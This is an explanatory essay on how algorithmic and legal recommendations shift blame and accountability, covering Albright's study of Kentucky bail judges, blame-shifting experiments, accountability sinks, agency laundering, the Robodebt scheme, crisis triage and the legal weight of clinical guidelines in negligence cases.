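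Her first method, called *difference-in-differences*, compares two changes over time. High-risk defendants received no recommendation before or after the law, so the change in their treatment shows what would probably have happened anyway. Before the law, 31 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants were released without money bail. That share rose by about 15 percentage points more than the share among high-risk defendants, an increase of roughly half. The Intercept (2020) reported a similar rise, of 13 points, in the months after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory.

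Before the law took effect, officers and judges could leave the risk level out of their conversations, but afterwards they had to discuss it. Some of the rise may therefore have come from judges hearing the level for the first time, which would be an effect of the prediction.

To deal with this, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is nearly the same as someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the person with 13 got the recommendation. People just below the line were then 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail, her term for release without money bail. The recommendation explains only part of this gap, because judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and fewer people just below the line had a previous felony conviction. Both differences already existed before the law, when the gap was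 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one, a method called *difference-in-discontinuities*, leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

The subtraction removes the whole effect of the label only if judges always heard the label before the law took effect. To estimate how often they did, Albright compared cases on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after. Dividing the first by the second suggests that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases, and that the law introduced the label and the recommendation together in the other 20 per cent.

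If *L* is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", the effect of the recommendation alone is then

*R* = 6.2 − 0.2 × *L*.

The gap of 6.5 percentage points that existed before the law puts an upper limit on *L*. Even if the label explained the whole gap, it would have done so in only 80 per cent of cases, so *L* could be at most 8.1 percentage points (6.5 ÷ 0.8). *R* therefore lies between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Of the defendants who scored 14 points, 16 per cent got lenient bail, so the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent relative to that rate.

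The two headline figures differ partly because of this correction and partly because they describe different people. The 50 per cent figure is an average over everyone at low or moderate risk, including first-time defendants whom judges often released anyway. The 30 to 40 per cent figure applies to people at the edge of the high-risk group. Albright concludes that the recommendation accounts for most of the original effect, but the percentages start from different baselines, which weakens that conclusion. In percentage points, the isolated effect is about a third of the raw effect. The 30 to 40 per cent range also leaves out sampling error, and her pre-law figures are based on less than three months of cases.

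A simpler check, with less arithmetic, is to look at misdemeanours (minor offences) in which the defendant had no points, meaning no missed court dates, convictions or pending cases. These made up about 7 per cent of the cases, and judges could see without a label that the defendants were low risk. Before the law, 66 per cent of them got lenient bail, and afterwards the figure rose by about 15 percentage points. That rise is hard to explain if the law only gave judges better information about risk.

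The judges did not necessarily reduce the number of people in jail, because defendants who can pay money bail are released anyway. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that risk-assessment reforms in both states had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations.

### A judge's reasons

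Albright explains the change with a model of what a judge stands to lose. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant released without money bail will commit misconduct, and *M* the cost of that to the judge. Let *q* be the chance that a defendant who is given money bail will stay in jail, and *D* the cost to the judge of having detained someone. The judge sets money bail when

*p* × *M* > *q* × *D*,

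that is, when the risk of misconduct is above *q* × *D* / *M*.

In the model, judges risk damage to their reputations, although Albright sometimes calls this "liability". She assumes that nobody blames a judge for misconduct by a defendant who paid money bail, because the judge had at least been strict. Nobody can tell whether a detained defendant would have caused trouble. The mistake that most damages a judge's reputation is therefore releasing someone without money bail who is then arrested for something worse.

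Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the defendants given money bail stay in jail and that each detention places a burden of 1 unit on the judge. If misconduct after a lenient decision places a burden of 5 units on the judge, the judge sets money bail for anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 0.5 × 1 / 5, or 10 per cent. Then the legislature recommends release. If something goes wrong, the judge can now point out that state law advised the decision, so the burden of misconduct drops to 3 units and the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. The judge now releases a defendant with a 12 per cent risk without money bail, although nobody's estimate of the risk has changed.

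With recommendations, judges became more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants but did not change how they treated others. This is the pattern we would expect if recommendations reduce the consequences judges face for a mistake. If recommendations only informed judges about risk, judges who already knew the risk level should not have changed their decisions. Albright told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

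### Would anything else produce the same result?

Several other explanations fit the Kentucky figures, and Albright's formula shows why they are difficult to separate. A judge might get no relief from blame by following the recommendation, but worry about criticism for rejecting it. In the formula, the penalty for misconduct would then stay at 5, while the penalty for detaining someone against the legislature's advice might rise from 1 to 1.67. The threshold would again be about 17 per cent.

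The effort of giving a reason would have the same effect. If it adds a third of a unit to the burden of setting money bail, the judge needs a risk of (0.5 + 0.33) / 5, which is also about 17 per cent. Saying "flight risk" takes little effort, but people often stay with a default even when leaving it is easy, particularly when they have a few minutes per case and more calls waiting.

Kentucky's judges may also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature. How much misconduct to tolerate in order to keep people out of jail is a political question, and a judge may think that elected legislators are entitled to answer it. On Raz's account of authority, she would then stop weighing that question herself, and concern about blame would not affect her decision. Judges would have little reason to give a software company's recommendation the same respect, so if this explanation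 is right, the Kentucky result is weaker evidence about commercial tools.

The recommendation may also have given judges information about risk. Albright treats the risk levels as relative, since a judge who hears "moderate" learns that the defendant is riskier than a low-risk one, but not how risky. A judge who had taken "moderate" to mean a one-in-three chance of trouble might infer from the new law that the true figure was much lower. The judge's prediction would then have changed even though the label had not. This objection is weaker for defendants with no points, because judges presumably already had a fairly accurate idea of their risk.

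But the blame explanation may not fully account for how judges treated those same defendants. Before the law, a third of them faced money bail. On the invented figures, a judge would ask for money from a defendant with a 3 per cent risk of misconduct only if misconduct hurt the judge more than sixteen times as much as detention did. Some judges may fear a scandal that much. Others were perhaps asking for whatever sum was customary for the charge, and the law interrupted that habit.

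Albright's wording has become more careful between versions. In the earlier version, Albright (2024) gave a single estimate of 40 per cent and wrote that recommendations provide judges with "reputational cover". In the 2025 text, she gives the range and refers to reduced liability. In the abstract on the bank's website, she says only that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which would include decisions to depart from a recommendation. In December 2025, she still listed it as a working paper that a journal had asked her to revise and resubmit.

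Recommendations also affect decisions in other settings, though the evidence there does less to explain why. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing guidelines, which recommend a prison term based on a worksheet. Officials sometimes made arithmetic mistakes on the worksheet, and the sentences imposed shifted with the mistaken recommendations. She also cites work by Hausman on US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after officials changed a risk tool so that it no longer recommended release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so he could not separate the two effects.

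### When people are watching

If judges follow recommendations to protect themselves, they should do so more when they have more to fear, such as when they are up for re-election. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, which studies bail judges who face competitive partisan elections and receive recommendations from an algorithm. The data, described in the appendix, cover 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 were up for re-election in 2017 and the other 38 served as the comparison group.

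The algorithm recommended detention for one defendant in five. Over the whole period, judges released 67 per cent of those defendants anyway. Just before the election, however, the judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

The return to normal suggests that judges had not simply come to trust the algorithm, since that trust would presumably have lasted. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so there is little sign that the extra detentions made anyone safer. Both findings fit the idea that judges avoid decisions they could be attacked for. They don't quite prove that the recommendations mattered, since every judge in the study received them. A judge who wanted to look tough before an election would probably have started with the high-risk defendants even if no algorithm had identified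 them. Albright mentions that the same researchers also found that judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. This also suggests fear of blame, but the effect doesn't depend on a recommendation.

People may also follow advice less when others can see them relying on it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a field experiment on the online labour platform Upwork, 450 freelancers sorted images with the help of AI recommendations. They knew that a human-resources specialist would evaluate their performance and that the best of them could win a better-paid contract. The experiment randomly varied whether the evaluator could also see how much each worker relied on the AI. When the evaluator could see this, workers used the recommendations less because they worried that relying on the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. Their performance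 suffered as a result.

The freelancers and the judges faced different risks. A freelancer competing for a contract wants to look skilled over many small tasks that won't make the news, while a judge can lose an election over a decision about one defendant. Following advice may therefore protect a judge from blame but make a freelancer look less skilled. A hospital doctor arguably faces both risks, since colleagues judge her competence every day and a single death can lead to an inquiry.

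### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

People can err by following a bad recommendation or by rejecting a good one. Kentucky's law recommended only leniency, so the study there shows how judges respond when advised to make the decision they consider dangerous. Advice to be strict should have the opposite effect, because a judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain is more exposed to blame than one who releases him without any recommendation.

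With the invented costs from before, and 8 units for misconduct after the judge has ignored a warning, the thresholds are these:

| What the judge is advised to do | Cost to the judge if a released defendant commits misconduct | Judge sets money bail above a risk of |
|---|---|---|
| Release without money bail | 3 | 17% |
| No advice | 5 | 10% |
| Set money bail | 8 | 6% |

A judge with no advice would release a defendant with an 8 per cent risk of failing to appear without requiring money bail, but a judge advised to set money bail would set it. Now suppose the algorithm estimates the risk at 15 per cent and recommends money bail, while the judge estimates it at 8 per cent because the defendant's employer has promised to drive him to court. This information is good and would normally change her decision, but she sets money bail because nobody will ask about the employer if the defendant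 fails to appear. States keep judges in the system partly to take such facts into account, but fear of being blamed for departing from a recommendation can stop judges from acting on them.

Albright gives examples of this fear. In Milwaukee in 2021, the district attorney faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who later killed people, and critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. A school therapist told the *New Yorker* that it would be hard to let a patient go once a tool had rated the patient high risk. New York judges, by contrast, routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. These are anecdotes, and the New York judges were describing a legal obligation, which excuses a decision better than a recommendation does.

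In bail decisions, some mistakes are also far easier to discover than others. If a judge follows bad advice to release a defendant, his new offence is public, although she can share the blame. Nobody learns of the mistake when she follows bad advice to detain a defendant who would have come to court. A judge who rejects advice to detain will be in the newspapers if the advice was right, and she gets no credit if it was wrong and the defendant comes to court. Following advice to detain is therefore safe for the judge whether or not the advice is right.

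Doctors deciding whether to admit a patient are in a similar position, because a death after a patient is sent home is much easier to notice than two unnecessary nights on a ward. They therefore already have reason to be cautious. A protocol that recommends admission in doubtful cases would reinforce that caution, while one that recommends sending low-risk patients home would work against it, much as Kentucky's law did.

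Judges would not necessarily do better by departing from recommendations more often. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. If fear of blame stopped these judges from overriding, most would become more accurate and the remaining tenth less accurate. But the judges in the election study followed the recommendation more closely without reducing misconduct, so following it more closely under pressure does not guarantee a better result.

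### Who gets punished

Albright measured what judges decided, but not whether anyone blamed them less for following the recommendation. Judges could be wrong about whether following it protects them from blame. Laboratory experiments come closer to measuring blame, because researchers can let participants pay to punish someone and see whom they choose.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) divided students in Zurich into groups of four to share 20 points worth real money. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and the second player 9 each and the other two, the receivers, 1 each. In some versions he could instead pass the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. One receiver, chosen at random, could then give up a point to take up to seven from the others. Both receivers had to state beforehand whom they would punish in each situation.

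In the main version, with 144 participants, the receivers held whoever made the choice responsible for an unfair split. They punished the first player if he chose it himself, but if he handed the choice to the second player, who then chose unfairly, they punished mainly the second player and the first very little. The first players seem to have expected this, since they handed over the choice three times as often when receivers could punish as when they could not. About 40 per cent of the second players given the choice chose the unfair split, which was enough to make delegating the most profitable option for a first player.

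Bartling and Fischbacher also tested variations of the game. In one, with 132 participants, the first player could leave the choice to a computerised die with a 40 per cent chance of an unfair result. He still avoided some punishment, but less than when he passed the choice to a person. In another, he could only be fair or delegate, so delegating was his least fair option, yet receivers punished him only slightly more for it. A further 96 people played the main game for ten rounds. Receivers did not learn to punish delegation more, and first players delegated increasingly often.

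The game shows that people can avoid much of the blame for a decision by handing it to someone else. This doesn't necessarily mean that following a recommendation provides cover, because the person who follows one chooses last instead of handing the choice on. In Kentucky, the judge chose after the legislature had given its advice, as the second player in the game chooses after the first gives up the choice. If observers blame whoever chose last, they will blame the judge, and the legislators will avoid punishment.

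The measure of responsibility that Bartling and Fischbacher propose supports the same conclusion. It is based on how much each player's action changed the probability of the unfair result, and it predicted punishment better than measures based on the outcome or the players' intentions. Applied loosely to Kentucky, this measure assigns most of the responsibility to the judge. For defendants at the edge of the high-risk group, the recommendation raised the chance of lenient bail from 16 per cent to about 21 or 22 per cent, so roughly three quarters of those who received lenient bail would have received it anyway.

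The comparison between the game and the courtroom is still imperfect. The second player earned 9 points instead of 5 by being unfair, which made him easy to resent, but a judge gains nothing when a released defendant commits a crime. The second player also received the choice without expert advice, so he could not claim to have trusted someone who knew better.

*Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl 2013) reports another experiment, in which the second player, an intermediary, could choose only between two unfair splits. The first player had ruled out a fair result by delegating, yet receivers punished him less than if he had chosen an unfair split directly, and they punished the intermediary more. They did not shift punishment this way when the intermediary could only start a random draw. It seems that even a worthless choice is enough to attract blame. If that holds outside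 the laboratory, a surgeon who can only accept or refuse a liver for the patient at the top of the list may, by accepting, attract blame for a ranking she could not change.

Having someone else announce a decision can also increase the punishment for it. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, the first player always made the decision, but in some groups a spokesperson announced it. When there was room to shift blame, receivers punished both of them more often and more heavily for an unfair split if the spokesperson announced it. Garofalo and Rott attribute the extra punishment to the way the spokespersons delivered the news. This suggests that when a doctor who followed a protocol tells a family about the result, the way she explains it may affect how much they blame her and the hospital.

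## When does a rule leave nobody answerable?

In the Zurich experiments, the players who lost money could always see who had made the choice, but people outside a laboratory often can't. Dan Davies, a former banking regulator, gives an example that Martin Sustrik quotes in his essay *Accountability sinks*. An airline gate attendant tells a passenger that his seat has gone to someone with more frequent-flyer points. The passenger points out how much he paid for his ticket, but the attendant can't do anything about it, and it is against company policy to let him speak to someone who can. The passenger wants to get angry but knows that he can't really blame the attendant.

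Davies calls such an arrangement an *accountability sink*. In a 2025 Salon interview, *Why the world stopped making sense*, he defines it as a mechanism that produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner". It depends on a break in communication. The attendant who hears the complaint cannot change the decision, and the complaint never reaches the managers who could. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a note on Davies's book *The Unaccountability Machine*, quotes him as saying that a sink works only if it stops affected people's reactions from influencing the system.

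The break can also leave managers ignorant of what their own rule does. In April 1999, 440 ground squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport from Beijing without import papers. Staff could not send them on to Athens or back, so they put them all through an industrial shredder, as a Dutch government department had ordered. The airline, KLM, later called the order unethical and said that its employees had been formally correct to obey but had made an "assessment mistake". Davies doubts that anyone had told the employees to assess such orders, and thinks it unrealistic to expect people to obey 99 times and rebel on the hundredth. The people behind the order had apparently assumed that it would work mainly as a threat and that staff would rarely have to carry it out.

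### Giving the power away

Davies proposes a "fundamental law" of accountability, under which people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By this law, accountability lies with whoever wrote the policy, not with the gate attendant. The law is harder to apply to people who once had the power to change a decision and gave it up.

Suppose an airline director buys a program that chooses which passengers to remove from overbooked flights. She signs a five-year contract under which nobody at the airline can alter the results. In the third year, the program separates a father from his four-year-old daughter. Under a literal reading of Davies's law, the director isn't accountable, because by then she can't change anything. Managers could then escape accountability by giving up their power to change decisions.

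The law works better if it also counts the power she had when she signed. She could have insisted on an override, so she has to answer for the lack of one, and for the kinds of mistake that anyone could have foreseen. Rubel, Castro and Pham's *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* uses an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a ship's captain gets drunk and wrecks his ship. The captain may be responsible for the wreck even if he was too drunk to steer, because his responsibility can be *traced* back to his decision to drink. If the program makes a mistake that nobody could have foreseen, the director deserves less blame, but she still has to explain why nobody could correct it.

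David Allen Green, writing in *Prospect*, describes a mismatch between what the public expects British ministers to account for and what they can control. A minister can hardly be blamed for a clerk's error that he never heard of. But unlike the gate attendant, he can find out what happened, explain it and change how the department handles such cases. Those powers seem to be enough to make him answerable.

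### How the person who decided disappears

Sometimes nobody can be singled out as responsible because too many people took part. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five people check a draft protocol containing a wrong dose, and that a careful checker has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the error. If all five are careful, the error gets past them only about 3 per cent of the time. But if each assumes the other four are careful and only skims the draft, cutting their own chance of noticing to 10 per cent, the error gets through about 59 per cent of the time.

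Each checker can truthfully say that if the other four had been careful, his own skimming would have raised the risk only from 3 to about 6 per cent. The hospital can avoid leaving nobody answerable by making one person responsible for the whole protocol, including the quality of the checking.

In other cases, only a few people made the decision, but they made it long before it was applied and far from the people it affected. Bovens and Zouridis described in 2002 how discretion can move from front-line officials to the people who design their systems. Sustrik gives an example from a credit company whose plastic cards had room for only 24 characters. When employees noticed that some applicants had longer names, the business team decided that redesigning the card for so few people wasn't worth it and that the company would reject them. The applicants never learned why. The business team may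 not have thought they were deciding who got credit, since they had been asked about card design.

In Australia, assessors use a tool that decides how much home care older people receive. They are in much the same position as the gate attendant, because the tool often underestimates people's needs and they are not allowed to correct a wrong result. The Centre for Public Integrity, a research organisation, criticised the tool in a 2026 report, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news article.

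People can also use a process to hide their own part in a decision, which Rubel, Castro and Pham call *agency laundering*, by analogy with money laundering. On their definition, an agent *a* launders her agency when all of these conditions hold:

1. *a* is morally responsible with respect to some domain *X*.
2. *a* ensures that *b*, which may be a process, a person or some other entity, has some causal responsibility with respect to *X*.
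3. *a* ascribes morally relevant qualities, such as relevance, neutrality or reliability, to *b*'s actions, whether explicitly or implicitly.
4. Because of conditions 2 and 3, *a* obscures the scope of her own causal responsibility with respect to *X*.
5. Because of condition 4, *a* fails to account adequately for events within *X* for which she is morally responsible.

Their main example is the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject without facing the anger of those who teach it. She has the authority to do it herself, but she gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows want the subject gone. When the teachers complain, she says that the committee decided. Abolishing the subject may have been reasonable, but she was wrong to prevent her colleagues from asking for her real reasons.

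In a variation, she again knows how the committee will vote, but sets it up because she believes departments should govern themselves democratically. The first four conditions may still hold, but the fifth does not. She owes her colleagues an explanation only for handing over the decision, and she can give an honest one.

The fifth condition is harder to apply when people disagree about what someone has to account for. In 2017, ProPublica journalists found that Facebook's advertising system let them target ads at users in an anti-Semitic category. Facebook explained that algorithms had created such categories from what users wrote in their profiles, and an executive said the company had never intended this use. Rubel and colleagues count this as agency laundering even if Facebook was only negligent, because the explanation left out why the company ran the system with so little supervision.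 They admit that people will dispute what Facebook was responsible for. Their reading also stretches the concept to cover a company that may only have given a true but incomplete answer, whereas the department head set out to mislead people.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how these problems can combine. The government used it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits dating back to 2010–11. The scheme relied heavily on *income averaging*, according to the summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry. Income averaging spreads a person's income for a year evenly over its 26 fortnights, which gives the wrong answer when benefits depend on fortnightly earnings and those earnings vary.

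Suppose, with invented rates, that an unemployed person receives $500 a fortnight. She can earn $100 without losing any benefit and then loses 50 cents for every further dollar. She has no work for the first half of the year and correctly claims $500 in each of those 13 fortnights, or $6,500. Then she finds a job that pays $1,600 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her income for the year is $20,800, which averages out at $800 a fortnight. Someone who earns $800 is entitled to only

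$500 − 0.5 × ($800 − $100) = $150.

Over 13 fortnights that comes to $1,950, so the calculation shows a debt of $4,550, although she owes nothing. Her neighbour earned $800 in every fortnight of the year, claimed for the same 13 and reported no income. He does owe $4,550. Their yearly totals are the same, so the total can't be used to tell an honest claimant from a dishonest one. She needs records of what she earned in each fortnight, perhaps from several years ago, to prove that she owes nothing.

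Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026) reports that in 2017 the welfare agency Centrelink took $11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother.

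The Department of Human Services developed the proposal and ran the scheme. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, and the Cabinet approved it. Officials had received advice in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about government, opened an investigation in early 2017. In 2018, the head of Human Services asked the department's chief lawyer whether the scheme was lawful, and it continued for another year.

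People inside the government and people who received the debts questioned the rule, but those who could have stopped the scheme did not act on the warnings in time. Catherine Holmes, the head of the Royal Commission, remarks in the preface to her report, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces in part, on how little interest anyone seems to have taken in whether the scheme was legal.

Holmes heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours. In her July 2023 report, she called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and criticised Morrison directly. In a sealed chapter, she recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution, according to The New Daily (2023). Parts of the report went to the federal police, two public-service watchdogs and the president of a regional law society, but the Commission didn't disclose the individuals' names. SBS reported that Holmes advised against a special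 compensation scheme as too complex and preferred higher welfare payments. A class action had already won some compensation.

One of the watchdogs, the National Anti-Corruption Commission, received six names and at first declined to investigate. In a statement printed in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*, it said it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not punish anyone or compensate the victims. A former High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, then reviewed the referrals and decided that an investigation was in the public interest, as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* recounts.

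In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. Serena Wilson, another public servant, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison. It found that shortcomings in the departments explained why he did not realise the advice he received was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

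The Commission examined particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, not the scheme as a whole. It found two people corrupt for misleading others, not for choosing a method that couldn't work. Who deserves blame for that choice is still unresolved. The explanation for Morrison's mistake is a fairly pure case of many hands, since it shifts the fault from a minister to "departments" in which many people each contributed a little.

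The Commission referred neither official to prosecutors. It concluded that there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because prosecutors can't use key statements from its investigation in a criminal court.

In practice, a person who received a false debt in 2017 had nobody who could properly explain it. A public inquiry made ministers and officials explain themselves, but this took until 2023 and required more than 958,000 government documents.

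### When shielding people is the aim

Davies set out to write a book about how terrible accountability sinks are, but he told Salon that after about a year he realised nobody could run a modern industrial society if individuals had to take every decision and answer for it personally. Some sinks are also desirable in themselves. We want a judge to apply the written law instead of her own preferences, even though this hands part of her decision to a policy.

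Sustrik goes further and argues that limiting personal accountability is often the aim. Academic tenure lets scientists pursue risky ideas without having to justify them to administrators. At Google, where he worked on keeping Gmail running, engineers wrote "blameless" reports after a failure, which looked for causes without accusing anyone. He argues that people who expect punishment will hide what they know.

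His most persuasive case is a collision at Los Angeles airport in 1991 that killed 35 people. An air traffic controller, Robin Lee Wascher, had cleared a jet to land on a runway where a smaller plane was waiting. When she realised what had happened, she went back to the control tower and told her supervisor. Nobody punished her. Months later, she gave a full account at the official hearings. Investigators could then look at the broken radar, the poor visibility and the other duties that distracted controllers, all of which her replacement would have faced too.

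Readers who commented on the essay objected that several of its examples show the opposite of an accountability sink. Boris Johnson took accountability on himself during the COVID-19 pandemic when he told officials to ignore procurement rules and said he would accept full legal responsibility. Another reader made the same point about managers at Bell Labs, who protected researchers by answering for them. Wascher also took responsibility when she could have kept quiet.

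These examples still support a version of Sustrik's argument, although the readers are right about them. Wascher wasn't punished, and most people would say she deserved little blame, yet she answered for her decision more fully than almost anyone involved in Robodebt. An institution can therefore protect people from punishment to get better explanations from them, whereas the gate attendant's airline protects its managers from having to explain anything.

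Blameless reviews have limits too. One reader asked how such a review would handle a reckless pilot, who may have his own reasons to take risks and lie about them. Sustrik agreed that the approach doesn't suit people acting in bad faith. As the reader pointed out, though, investigators may not know at the start whether someone is acting in bad faith.

### Choosing who gets the ventilator

Crisis triage, in which hospitals decide whom to treat first when they can't treat everyone, is a medical example of deliberate shielding. Sustrik quotes an emergency doctor in Las Vegas who was sorting patients after a mass shooting in October 2017. According to the textbook, the most experienced doctor should run triage, but he was needed inside. With no time for anything more formal, he handed it to a nurse who had been watching him work.

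When a shortage lasts for weeks, hospitals can plan ahead and give the choice to a separate triage team that applies written criteria, so that the doctor at the bedside doesn't have to choose between her own patients. Besides sparing her distress, this takes the decision away from someone who owes loyalty to each patient in her care and may favour the one she knows best. She may also fear blame, which seems to have changed how judges set bail.

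Having a team allocate ventilators by score can still leave nobody answerable. Suppose a doctor's patient has a worse score than another patient, so the team gives the other patient the last ventilator. The doctor notices that her patient's score includes a kidney result from before yesterday's dialysis. If she can call the team and have the score recalculated within the hour, she can still get the mistake corrected, even though she no longer chooses who gets the ventilator. If the team accepts no calls, she has to tell the family about a decision that she knows rests on an outdated result and that she can't challenge.

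The family may instead object to the criteria, for example because they count an old disability against the patient. The team can't rewrite its criteria in the middle of the night, and probably shouldn't, because the next family would then face different rules. But it should be able to tell the family who wrote the criteria and who will consider the objection.

### Telling shielding from evasion

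To be a legitimate shield, a rule therefore needs a named owner whom the people affected can identify and who has the power to change it. A committee can be the owner if one person has to speak for it. With a named owner, the rule's many contributors can't each pass responsibility to the others, and people know where to complain. Naming an owner isn't enough, though. NHS Blood and Transplant was plainly in charge of the liver score, but Sarah Meredith still had no way to challenge her place in the ranking.

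People also need to be able to appeal to someone who can change the result. A complaints desk isn't enough if its staff can only repeat the policy. Tin Tức reports that in September 2026 the Australian MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when an automated system has made a decision about them, explain the grounds and let them ask for a review. For older people whose care needs the assessment tool has underestimated, how much that review helps will depend on whether the reviewer may overrule the tool.

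Appeals help only the people who make them. If a rule wrongly creates debts for 1,000 people and 50 of them appeal and win, the other 950 may go on paying. The rule's owner therefore also needs a duty to revise it when appeals or other evidence show that it is wrong. Davies thinks restoring this kind of feedback matters more than restoring accountability as such. The Centre for Public Integrity's proposals include compulsory audits and an independent body that can investigate automated systems. These measures could reveal errors even where nobody has appealed.

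## Does following a guideline protect a clinician in court?

Appeals and audits can correct a rule for future patients, but a patient it has already harmed may want compensation. She will usually sue the doctor or the hospital, and the doctor's natural defence is that he followed the guideline. Judges in England and the United States treat this as evidence in his favour, but it seldom settles the case. Lawmakers in Maine and Italy tried to make it a stronger defence, with limited success.

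### What a patient has to prove

Suppose the woman of 72 with atrial fibrillation takes the anticoagulant her doctor prescribed, falls again and bleeds into her brain. To win a negligence claim, she must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that he breached it by giving her care below the required standard, and that the breach caused a harm he could have foreseen and avoided (Hurwitz, *Legal and political considerations of clinical practice guidelines*, 1999). He owed her a duty because she was his patient, and the drug probably made the bleed worse. The dispute will be about whether prescribing it fell below the required standard, a question on which a guideline can help.

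A bleed alone doesn't prove that a clinician's choice was unreasonable. In English law, according to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, people are liable for failing to make a reasonable choice, not for making one that turns out to be wrong.

In most negligence cases, a judge compares the defendant with an ordinary reasonable person. That doesn't help much in judging a prescription, because ordinary people don't write them. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge, McNair, compared the doctor with other doctors instead. Under the *Bolam test*, quoted in *Differentiating Negligent Standards of Care in Diagnosis*, a doctor is not negligent if he followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in the field accepts as proper. If some responsible doctors prescribe anticoagulants to patients who fall and others do not, either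 choice passes the test.

On its own, *Bolam* might let a group of doctors make a poor practice lawful by agreeing on it. The House of Lords, then the highest court, addressed this in *Bolitho* by requiring the judge to be satisfied that the experts' opinion "has a logical basis". *Can Research Articles Published in Medical Journals be Used as Expert Evidence* quotes the further requirement that the experts have considered the comparative risks and benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. Testimony from a professor who says he never considers falls when prescribing anticoagulants would therefore do little to help the doctor. The same reasoning applies to guidelines, so a doctor who followed one could still be negligent if its recommendation had no logical basis.

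Neither test governs what a doctor must tell the patient. *Reasonable expectations of privacy in non-disclosure of familial genetic risk* explains that, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery*, judges no longer rely on professional opinion to decide which risks and alternatives a patient should have heard about. A guideline that supports the drug therefore does not protect the doctor from a complaint that they never mentioned bleeding. *Bolam* still applies to matters of clinical judgement, according to *Ten years on*.

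### The risk stays with the doctor

Under *Bolam*, the standard of care comes from what responsible doctors do. A guideline may not describe that, because committees write some guidelines to change what doctors do. Hurwitz concludes that the mere existence of a guideline does not show that following it was reasonable or that departing from it was negligent. An expert witness can present a guideline as evidence of accepted practice, but it does not replace the expert's testimony.

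A doctor who departs from a guideline has a stronger defence if other doctors share the reason for doing so. In 1990, an Australian family doctor, Cranley, was charged with misconduct for prescribing injectable diazepam, a sedative, to heroin users, contrary to the national guidelines on methadone. The medical board found him guilty. The Supreme Court of Western Australia heard that a minority of doctors supported his approach, which aimed to reduce the harm of drug use, and upheld his appeal.

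But by the same reasoning, a doctor who follows a faulty guideline can be held liable. Courts expect doctors to use their discretion, and American courts have rejected the defence that guidelines had corrupted a clinician's judgement. The guideline's authors are harder to sue because they do not deal directly with the patient. Hurwitz therefore argues that when a faulty guideline causes harm, the clinicians who follow it are likely to bear the added liability.

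His argument was partly a prediction, because he had found no British case that tested whether guideline authors could be liable. The only published study of American litigation found that guidelines played a relevant or pivotal role in proving negligence in less than 7 per cent of malpractice actions. He also saw that his premise could weaken if nearly every doctor followed a guideline, because the guideline would then describe accepted practice and a doctor who departed from it might have a case to answer. By the same logic, a doctor who followed a popular but faulty guideline would probably pass the *Bolam* test and would have to worry mainly about *Bolitho*.

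British officials sent doctors mixed messages about how much freedom guidelines left them. The NHS Executive stated that nobody could use clinical guidelines to "mandate, authorise or outlaw" treatments. But in 1999 the Department of Health warned that anyone assessing a doctor's performance would take into account a failure to meet the standards in its guidelines (quoted in Hurwitz, 2004, *How does evidence based guidance influence determinations of medical negligence?*).

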